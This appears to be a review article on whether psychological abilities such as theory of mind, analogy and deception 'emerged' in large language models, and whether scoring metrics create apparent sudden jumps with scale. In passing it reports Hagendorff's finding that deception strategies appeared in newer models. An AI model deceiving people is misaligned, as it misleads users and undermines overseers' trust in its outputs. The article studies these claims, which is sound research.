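# Claims that psychological abilities "emerged" in language models, and whether the metrics created them

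## What do these studies mean by "emerged"?

In 2023 and 2024, scientific journals published several studies reporting that psychological abilities had "emerged" in large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) raised this possibility for theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) reported that deception had emerged, and *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) reported the same of reasoning by analogy. During this period, machine-learning researchers disputed whether abilities in language models emerge at all. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden gains come from the way researchers score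 the answers.

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers both use the word "emerged", often citing the same paper for it, but they frequently mean different things. Whether a model has an ability, whether the ability appeared suddenly, and whether the model's size caused it are separate questions, and a study can answer one well without having any bearing on the others.

### Language models and psychological tests

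A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It processes text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that much of this literature studies, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, using more than 400 billion tokens of text, largely from the web.

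That stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then usually train it further, on examples of good replies and on human judgements of its replies, until it responds to the text as a request. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are chat-tuned in this way. The variant of GPT-3 that Webb and colleagues tested, text-davinci-003, had also been trained with human feedback. An early GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore differ in much more than size.

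Researchers can learn more from a model than its final answer, because it produces a probability for each possible continuation. In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character named Sam looks inside before she reads the label. ChatGPT-4 had to predict what she would tell a friend she had found. With its "temperature" set to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely continuation almost every time, it answered popcorn. Kosinski then raised the temperature to 1, so that the model chose continuations in proportion to their probability, and collected 1,000 answers, of which 88.5% were popcorn and 11.5% were chocolate.

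Webb and colleagues took a more direct route and read the probabilities off the model. For the multiple-choice version of one of their tests they attached each answer choice to the problem in turn and computed

score = (1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)],

where n is the number of tokens in the choice and each probability depends on the problem and on the tokens already in place. The choice with the highest score counted as the model's selection. On an item with two options, a model that gives the right one 51% and a model that gives it 99% earn the same mark, and the dispute over metrics starts from that fact.

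Machine psychology is the study of language models with experiments and tests from psychology. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes going beyond performance benchmarks to examine patterns of behaviour as an experimental psychologist would. The first version of the paper had "emergent capabilities" in its subtitle, and the later one still lists the "discovery of emergent abilities" among the field's aims. The method has well-known problems. As *The Personality Illusion* (2025) points out, many psychological tasks rely on assumptions about the test-taker that do not carry over cleanly to machines, and a model's training text may have included the test or something close to it.

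### The definition of 2022

Most of these authors cite a machine learning paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Plotted against scale, performance is "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached", and then climbs well above chance.

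That definition claims both that the performance curve changes sharply and that someone who had seen only the small models could not have predicted the change. The two usually occur together, but not always. People with a good theory can predict a sharp change, and a gradual improvement can surprise people who expected performance to level off.

Arithmetic is the standard example of a sharp rise. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a Google model, the rise came at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore do not treat the threshold as a fixed property of the ability, and they expect better training data to lower it. How steep the rise looks also depends on which model sizes exist.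 For three-digit addition, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures of 1% accuracy at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The largest of these models is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, and the figures include no model in between.

Word in Context, a benchmark of semantic understanding, is a better example of unpredictability. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when prompted with one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a differently built model of similar size. Google's PaLM, which has broadly the same design as GPT-3, later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. More scale had been enough, which even GPT-3's developers had not foreseen.

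"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the quantity of training text or the computation used in training. Wei and colleagues plot computation and parameters, but not the quantity of text, because many developers hold it constant across the sizes of one model. These measures can diverge. Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, an earlier model, but took a similar amount of computation to train. The points on a typical curve in Wei and colleagues' graphs come from one family of models, trained in much the same way at different sizes, so readers can attribute differences in performance to scale, which they couldn't do with a collection of unrelated models.

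In one sentence late in the paper, Wei and colleagues write that the tasks are also unpredictable in the sense that they are "not explicitly included in pre-training". This is a different, looser sense of emergence, because a small model may well do something that nobody trained it to do, and larger models may do it a little better at every step. They concede that people use "emergence" informally and can reasonably interpret it in many ways.

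### "More Is Different" and the complex-systems objection

Wei and colleagues trace their idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They adapted their general definition from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." They liken the jump in a model's score to a phase transition, such as water freezing. *Emergence* (2025), an overview of the concept from physics to sociology, credits Wei and colleagues' paper with making the concept "concrete and rigorous" and reports more than 5,500 citations of the paper.

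Krakauer and two colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, think the borrowing went wrong. They take Anderson's "different" to mean that a large system can be described in a new and shorter way. Tracking a liquid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every one, but fluid dynamics can predict what the liquid will do from a few bulk quantities. These quantities are "coarse-grained", meaning that they discard the molecular detail without losing the power to predict. A claim of emergence must at least show that a description of this kind exists, but it doesn't have to show that anything happened abruptly.

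Krakauer and colleagues also would not treat an abrupt change as enough for emergence, since a computer program can go from useless to useful in one step when its last loop is added. They doubt the analogy with freezing water too, because temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can vary, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters and a vast body of human writing. Language models take in their structure from outside, as brains and economies do, and for such systems they want evidence about the internal mechanism as well as the outward behaviour.

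Krakauer and colleagues give OthelloGPT as an example of what such evidence might look like. It is a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Nobody compared networks of different sizes, but the case is closer to emergence in this sense than a jump on a benchmark is. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because another study described the supposed board model as a bag of heuristics, and because the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves is weak.

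Most of the field has not adopted the complex-systems standard. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that most of the roughly 100 papers they surveyed equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of an ability as models or data grow. Krakauer and colleagues admit that there is no agreed definition, so theirs is a proposal about how to use the word and cannot refute a finding. All three psychological studies rely on models' answers, and Hagendorff expressly declines to make claims about inner states. By the complex-systems standard, none of these studies could establish emergence even if every reported score were correct. That standard does not settle whether the models can do what the scores suggest.

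### Three senses in the psychological papers

In the psychological papers, "emerged" carries at least three meanings, and it helps to give each a fixed name.

*Sudden emergence*, the sense Wei and colleagues use, means that an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with a sharp change that could not be predicted from the smaller models. Demonstrating it requires a matched series of models with enough sizes to reveal how performance changes with scale. An *untrained ability* is one that nobody deliberately trained. A single model can demonstrate it if someone knows what went into its training. A *version difference* means that newer models pass a test that older ones fail, whatever the cause. It is the easiest to show because it takes only two models and a test.

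Kosinski mainly uses "emerged" to mean that a model gained an ability it was not trained to have. He hypothesizes that theory of mind need not be engineered into a machine, since it may arise "as a byproduct of AI being trained to achieve other goals". Language is full of people holding mistaken beliefs, so tracking those beliefs would help a system predict language. The first preprint was titled "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models". The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has a neutral title and a more cautious abstract, in which a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged as "an unintended by-product of LLMs' improving language skills".

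In his introduction, Kosinski lists earlier surprises from language models, including arithmetic and translation, notes that their creators neither engineered nor anticipated them, and cites the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues for the statement that they "emerged spontaneously". "Spontaneously" here means that nobody intended it. The cited paper defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in small models and appears past a threshold of scale. Kosinski's description of his own results suggests there was no threshold, since he twice calls the progress "gradual". His comparison of eleven models shows a difference between versions. Four of the models have the same estimated size, 175 billion parameters, but their scores range from none of the tasks to a fifth of them.

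He also uses the word in another sense when discussing whether a machine could understand anything, writing that neural networks have "emergent properties that are not present in individual neurons". This contrast between a whole and its parts is closer to Anderson than anything else in the three papers. But it applies equally to small and large networks, so it cannot support a claim about what changes as networks get larger.

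Hagendorff uses "emerged" mainly to describe a difference between earlier and later models. In the abstract of the journal version, *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), he states that strategies of deception emerged in state-of-the-art models "but were nonexistent in earlier LLMs". "Earlier" refers only to age, but the ten models he compared also differ in maker, training method and size. In his discussion, he also describes deception as an untrained ability, which nobody set out to build into the models and which arose as "a side effect of their language processing". He then suggests that models can take up deceptive strategies once they have "a large enough number of parameters". This is conjecture, because his experiments do not isolate the number of parameters.

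Hagendorff cites Wei and colleagues for the observation that models, as they grow more complex, show abilities "neither predicted nor intended by their designers". Their definition of emergence includes prediction but not intention, although their remark about tasks missing from pre-training comes close to it. A threshold would mark sudden emergence, but Hagendorff cannot supply one. He grants that it is "difficult to define a threshold" above which a model can deceive, and he says much the same about the understanding of false beliefs.

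Webb and colleagues are the most consistent of the three. They ask whether a model can solve new problems "zero-shot, without any direct training", meaning without having practised the task or seen worked examples in the prompt. They call the ability emergent because GPT-3 solved problems this way. Krakauer and colleagues, who sort the literature by how it uses the term, likewise place this paper with those that call an ability "emergent" if the model was not explicitly trained for it. The main results concern one model, and the supplementary tests cover earlier variants of GPT-3 that differ in their later training, so the paper does not plot performance against size or claim to. The paper still cites Wei and colleagues among the works on "the emergent capabilities of LLMs" to which its results add. Because GPT-4 judged analogies between stories better than GPT-3, Webb and colleagues also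 think it likely that "further scaling" will improve this skill, though the two models may differ in other ways that matter.

Calling an ability untrained means only that no developer, so far as outsiders know, made it a target. All three papers still attribute their findings to the training text. Kosinski describes exposure to somewhat similar tasks as "inevitable and central to our argument"; Hagendorff supposes that the models learned from descriptions of deceptive behaviour; Webb and colleagues remark that natural language is "replete with analogies". Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the more of the world language already contains, the less surprising it is that a system trained on language picks it up. They add that the training data are typically unknown, which makes it hard to tell a general ability from the recall of similar examples.

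Readers who see only the word "emerged" and a citation can easily confuse one sense with another. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which presents software for running psychological experiments on language models, cites Webb and colleagues alongside Wei and colleagues for the statement that "scaling up language models has led to emergent abilities", although Webb's analogy study did not vary model scale. *Making sense of transformer success* ties Kosinski's results to model size, with no theory of mind below 100 billion parameters, the level of a three-year-old at 175 billion and that of a seven-year-old at "over 1 trillion". The last figure refers to GPT-4, whose size Kosinski lists as unknown.

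## How can the choice of metric make steady progress look sudden?

The dispute over metrics concerns only one of the three senses of "emerged", sudden emergence. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that a family of models can improve steadily with size while its published scores stay near zero and then jump. The argument does not cover whether anyone trained the ability or whether the largest model really has it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, named the paper one of two outstanding papers in its main track (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*).

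### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from a model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a single token, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs little. Researchers have found, across many kinds of network, that average loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, training data or computation increase. Schaeffer and colleagues write the curve for a model with N parameters as

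loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so that loss shrinks as N grows. They use this formula only as an illustration, and another smooth decline would serve as well.

Loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so p = exp(−loss). As the model gets larger, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that a correct answer consists of L tokens, and that the scoring rule gives credit only if the model gets all of them right. If each token has the same chance p of being right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

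share of fully correct answers ≈ p^L,

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p).

The number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line as p rises. The share of fully correct answers hugs zero for much of the range and then climbs steeply. For an answer of five tokens the two formulas give:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Fully correct answers (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
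| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

If each token in a five-token answer has the same independent chance of being correct, raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token per answer on average and adds 14 percentage points to the share of fully correct answers. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one wrong token on average, but adds 42 points.

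GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition rose from 1% to 8% to 80% as the models grew. We can run the same arithmetic backwards on these scores to estimate the accuracy per digit. If each answer were three independent digits, that accuracy would be the cube root of each score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The estimate is rough, since some sums have four digits and a token can hold more than one digit. But a model that gets 43% of digits right has plainly learned something about addition.

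Longer answers delay the rise in score. To score as well on L-token answers as a smaller model does on single-token answers, a model needs a loss L times lower. If a tenfold increase in parameters halved the loss, five-token answers would require a model about 210 times as large. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove a result of the same form, in which requiring k fields to be correct at once multiplies the necessary scale by k^(1/α), where α is a positive rate of improvement. They also tested it on current models ranging from weak to middling. On a problem with a multi-field answer, the exact score stayed near zero until a single model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly.

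Even one-token answers produce a bend in the accuracy curve, because accuracy is then an exponential function of the loss, as Miranda pointed out in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Longer answers exaggerate the bend, because their accuracy is the product of several such probabilities. That product, p^L, is still a continuous function of model size. On a logarithmic vertical axis, it climbs from the start, even where an ordinary axis shows a flat line.

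The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say this is untrue, but they keep the assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. In their appendix they also assume that every token is equally hard, and say that this is false too. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, notes that the model often forgot to carry a 1 in arithmetic, so digits that depend on a carry are harder than the rest. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues more generally that token errors are correlated, and cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text mattered for performance on later tasks.

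Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.9 of getting each token right in a five-token answer. If its errors are independent, 59% of its answers will be fully correct. If the errors always occur together, so that the model gets either all five tokens right or all five wrong, 90% will be fully correct. The expected number of wrong tokens is 0.5 in both cases, because expected values add whether or not the errors are linked. Clustered errors therefore weaken the distortion, and p and the answer length L are not enough to determine exactly how steep the exact-match curve should be.

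### What the four metrics reward

*Exact string match* gives 1 if the model's output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. p^L describes the behaviour of this all-or-nothing scoring. A sum with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as a sum that is wrong throughout. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) uses this example to explain why small models look worse than they are.

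*Token edit distance* is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. It is approximately L(1 − p), but slightly higher in practice because models sometimes write too many or too few tokens. (The paper's appendix gives the distance as L(1 − ε) in both the preprint and the final version, but ε is the error rate, so the expression should be Lε. The formula in the main text is correct.) Edit distance gives credit for partly correct answers but doesn't measure numerical closeness. If every digit is a token, a wrong first digit adds as much to the distance as a wrong last one.

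*Multiple-choice grade* gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise. This threshold can make the score jump even when the answer is short. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the mechanism with a hidden score z = a log s + b, which rises steadily with scale s, and a benchmark score that is 1 if z exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. On an item with two options, a series of models might give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51, and their grades would be 0, 0, 0 and 1.

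The *Brier score* uses the probability a model gives the correct option. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, so lower is better. The same four models would score 0.36, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24, with no jump at the end. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 99% scores 0.0001.

A test has many items, however, and its multiple-choice score is the share of items on which the model has crossed the threshold. A threshold metric can produce a false jump in that share, but only if many items are similar enough in difficulty to be crossed at about the same model size. If some are crossed early and others late, the score climbs gradually. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues list a multiple-choice version of simple arithmetic among the tasks that improve smoothly.

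### Too few items and too few large models

Schaeffer and colleagues name two further causes. One is resolution, the smallest difference in performance that a test can detect. When a score counts whole items, the resolution is 1 divided by the number of items, so scores on a 20-item test move in steps of 5 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is about 3%, like the one in the top row of the table above, would score zero on such a test more than half the time, and a reader would conclude that it can't do the task. On 2,000 items, the same model would get about 62 right.

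The problems of all-or-nothing scoring and small tests compound each other, because the scoring pushes weak models' scores so low that a small test can't distinguish them from zero. Some BIG-Bench tasks were small, including a 32-item test of logical arguments on which Wei and colleagues reported emergence. But the original GPT-3 arithmetic tests had 2,000 items each, so each item was worth 0.05% of the score. The requirement that answers be exactly right may explain why the smaller GPT-3 models looked so weak on these tests, since a shortage of items hardly can.

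The other cause is a shortage of large models. If a developer trains only two models, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.98, the exact-match score goes from 3% to 90% in one step, and the results don't show the gradual climb between them. Such gaps are common among the largest models in a family. According to Wei and colleagues' table of models, Gopher goes from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, and Chinchilla from 7.1 billion to 70 billion.

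### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on GPT-3, the model family for which researchers had originally reported emergent arithmetic. Its developers had given models of eight sizes ten kinds of arithmetic problem and counted only exact answers as correct. The largest model solved 25.5% of four-digit additions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved less than 10% of either kind, and the developers described a "significant jump" between the two models.

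In March 2023, outside researchers had access to only four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues tested all four on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, giving two worked examples before each problem. They sampled answers at temperatures of 0 and 1, then scored the same answers with different metrics.

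When the target had four or five digits, the family's accuracy showed the familiar leap, but the token edit distance of the same answers improved steadily from one model size to the next. Each digit added to the target, from one up to five, reduced accuracy by a roughly constant factor and increased edit distance by a roughly constant amount, which is close to what the formulas predict.

In the second part of the test, the researchers kept accuracy as the metric and generated more problems. All four models scored above chance on both addition and multiplication, whereas small models with no ability to do either would have kept scoring zero. The paper does not say how many problems were added. Beating chance is a low bar here, because guessing digits at random would produce a given four-digit answer only once in 10,000 tries. The result shows that the smaller models had some ability to do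 arithmetic, though it may have been too little to make them useful for calculation.

The strength of this design is that both curves come from the same answers, so the difference in their shapes must come from the scoring. Its weakness is that it includes only four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and four points cannot rule out a bend in that gap. Schaeffer and colleagues blame the same sparse sampling for the appearance of leaps, but it can just as easily hide a real one.

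An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), reports the probabilities that models of the GPT-3 family gave to different answers to "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models gave more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones began to give more to multiples of 4 and of 6, and the largest gave a high probability to 24. Exact match scores the first two groups zero, although the second group's answers reflected something about multiplication that the first group's did not. This is a single problem chosen as an illustration, but it shows one form that partial progress can take.

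### Where the leaps appear in BIG-Bench

Other companies kept their models private in 2023, so Schaeffer and colleagues used those models' published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks for language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, and performance on most of them improved smoothly with model size, while on others it stayed near zero and then jumped.

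They reasoned that a real leap in ability should be visible under any sensible metric, whereas an artefact should appear only under certain ones. They first searched the results with an "emergence score", a statistic that flags a large overall rise concentrated in few steps. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks prefer, at most 5 showed any possible emergence, and many of those 5 were all-or-nothing or threshold metrics. Because the score can only suggest emergence, they also used *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list compiled by hand by Wei, who co-wrote the 2022 definition. The cases annotated there showed emergence under 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of those cases.

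That last figure is the most quoted in the paper, but the paper doesn't compare it with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics. If most BIG-Bench tasks use one of them, then most emergent tasks will too, whatever the cause. The finding that most metrics show no leaps is open to a similar doubt, since a metric used on only a handful of tasks has few chances to show one. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, which helps their case, but the counts alone cannot separate the effect of a metric from the effect of the tasks people use it on.

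The list matters for psychology because it includes the tasks "social IQa", "strange stories" and "analogical similarity". When Wei and colleagues sorted BIG-Bench by topic, analogical reasoning, social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the five topics with the highest share of emergent tasks. Arithmetic, the standard example of emergence, had a relatively low share.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to leap under the multiple-choice grade metric, and the leaps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score. Wei and colleagues list thirteen LaMDA models between 2.1 million and 137 billion parameters, so LaMDA also covers its range of sizes better than GPT-3 does.

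A smoothly improving Brier score can still mislead, because the score can improve when a model becomes less overconfident, even if it knows no more. A model that guesses blindly between two options and always puts 99% on its guess has an average Brier score of about 0.49. A model that gives each option 50% knows just as little but gets a better score, 0.25. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in three multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped. As the models grew, their probabilities became less extreme, and loss fell for both the right and wrong options. The two losses began to separate only at a certain size, where accuracy rose substantially. Part of the smooth improvement among small models may therefore have been a loss of overconfidence, with little gain in telling right answers from wrong ones. A stricter check would track how strongly the models favor the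 right option over the wrong ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few will look like sudden leaps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families multiply to 88,000. The true number is probably lower still, because a task is unlikely to use every metric. Even tens of thousands of combinations, however, are enough to produce apparent leaps by chance.

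### Making vision networks "emerge"

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the argument and tried to create a sudden leap through their choice of metric. They knew of no reports of sudden abilities in networks that process images, which researchers usually score more leniently. If strict scoring is enough to produce a leap, it should produce one in these networks too.

They first trained small autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild an approximation of it, on a standard set of natural photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the middle layer got wider. Then they defined a new metric, the share of test images that a network rebuilds with an error below a cutoff. With suitably chosen cutoffs, the small networks rebuilt almost nothing and the larger ones appeared to acquire the ability suddenly.

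Two more experiments used classification. In the first, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, and their accuracy followed an ordinary S-shaped curve as the networks grew. The researchers then gave credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly, using sets of 6, 8 or 10 images, for example. The curve became steeper and resembled a published case of emergence from BIG-Bench, especially when they plotted only a few network sizes. In the second experiment, transformers, the type of network behind language models, classified handwritten characters from many alphabets. The same effect appeared when they had to classify every image in a short sequence correctly to get credit.

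The formula p^K applies to the digit experiment because the K test images are independent of one another. A network that is right 70% of the time gets ten out of ten only 3% of the time. At 90% accuracy the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Miranda described the vision work to AIhub as an interventional experiment, in which changing one variable produces the effect. It shows that a metric can create an apparent leap in networks that improve gradually. It can't show how many of the leaps in language models arose this way, because nobody disputes that the vision networks improved gradually.

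### An older observation and a limited claim

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues credited Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced BIG-Bench in 2022, with observing that accuracy on a task can rise sharply without a similarly sharp change in loss, and with discussing whether the metric might be partly responsible. Schaeffer and colleagues then made testable predictions from this idea.

In the paper that defined emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues had also considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among models of up to about 27 billion parameters, whose scores were still close to chance. On the three tasks that required a written answer, though, the loss curve also bent at the model size where scores began to rise sharply. They judged the metric to be an incomplete explanation at best, partly because sudden jumps also occurred on classification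 tasks, where partial credit is not an issue, and partly because scores on three tasks with written answers jumped under every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partial matches with a reference text.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer most of this. Classification tasks use multiple-choice grade, which also has a threshold. BLEU and ROUGE are harsh too, even though they give partial credit. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so if any share is zero, the whole score is zero. A three-word output that matches its three-word target perfectly therefore scores zero because it has no run of four words. In simulations, the version of ROUGE that BIG-Bench uses fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. They do not analyse BLEURT in their appendix, and the elbow in the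 loss remains unexplained.

The final paper makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the abilities reported earlier appear to be mirages, and they state that they are not claiming language models "cannot display emergent abilities". The preprint of May 2023 had a similar disclaimer, but it also described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, the choice of metric is "possibly responsible for some" of those claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues now allow that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. They mention with interest a rival hypothesis that language consists of many discrete skills, and that a task needing several of them becomes possible only once a model is large enough to have learned them all.

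They write that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from a model, and they don't say that harsh metrics are wrong. Miranda told AIhub that schools give partial credit for a forgotten carry, and that one mistake does not show that a pupil can't do mathematics. But someone who relies on a model to add up an invoice has less use for four correct digits out of five. Wei and colleagues thought exact match was the only sensible metric for unscrambling words. Kosinski gives credit on his theory-of-mind tasks only if a model answers every part correctly, and this rule has a similar justification because it guards against lucky guesses. Such a rule can be right for deciding whether a model has an ability but misleading about how quickly the ability developed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice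 of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them.

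## Do some abilities still appear suddenly when the metric is continuous?

Some defenders of sudden emergence accept that a continuous metric gives a smoother curve but deny that this makes the sharp curve an illusion. Others report abilities that stay at chance level and then improve suddenly even under a continuous metric.

### Wei's defence of exact answers

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answers several criticisms of the 2022 definition and argues that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help test addition.

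He accepts that a smoother substitute metric would be very useful if researchers could measure it in small models and use it to predict the exact score of a large one. When he wrote the post, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

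Wei also grants that accuracy might rise smoothly if developers trained models of every intermediate size. Performance would still be flat up to some size, and nobody could predict the later rise from the flat part. This supports the unpredictability in his definition better than it supports the sharp change. Windows on Theory's blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily, while her chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. With a hurdle, we know to measure height. A long piece of reasoning depends on many steps going right, but before anyone has solved the task, we may not know how to divide it into steps we could track.

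The metric argument is weaker for tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes and then rises steeply. If accuracy were p^L and p rose steadily, accuracy could never fall. Wei doubts that any change of metric would make these curves look smooth or predictable.

### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) published the best-known report of a threshold under continuous metrics, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

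On eight of the sets, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions; C-Eval, a similar collection in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve, so model size made no visible difference at a given loss.

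A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N₀ and α are positive constants and L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove. If an ability appears only when loss is below some value η, the model needs more than

N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while the ability has a definite starting point.

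Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to improve at the same loss threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but it got no better than 0.75 while loss was above the threshold. (They add up the squared errors for all four options, so their scores are higher than those in the two-option examples above.) A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, so the early improvement may only be the drop in overconfidence described above.

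They make the same criticism of the 2023 result for LaMDA, in which leaps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer's team divided the score by the number of options, because one of the smallest model's scores would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curve mostly showed the smaller models improving toward the level of guessing.

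In Du and colleagues' results, scores climb gradually once the loss has passed the threshold, so the change is more a bend than a jump. They did not apply continuous metrics to the word problems. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their training text and how they divided it into tokens. Loss does not always determine ability, either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on later tasks, after a shift in the kind of data.

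### How the wrong options disturb the score

All three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They and their co-authors examined five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, tracing each item through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

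The calculation starts with the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales:

p(correct, given the options) = p(correct) / [p(option 1) + p(option 2) + …].

The item then counts as right if the correct option has the highest probability. At each stage, the researchers measured how strongly each item's score correlated with training compute. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the first probability, but only 40% did after the rescaling. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

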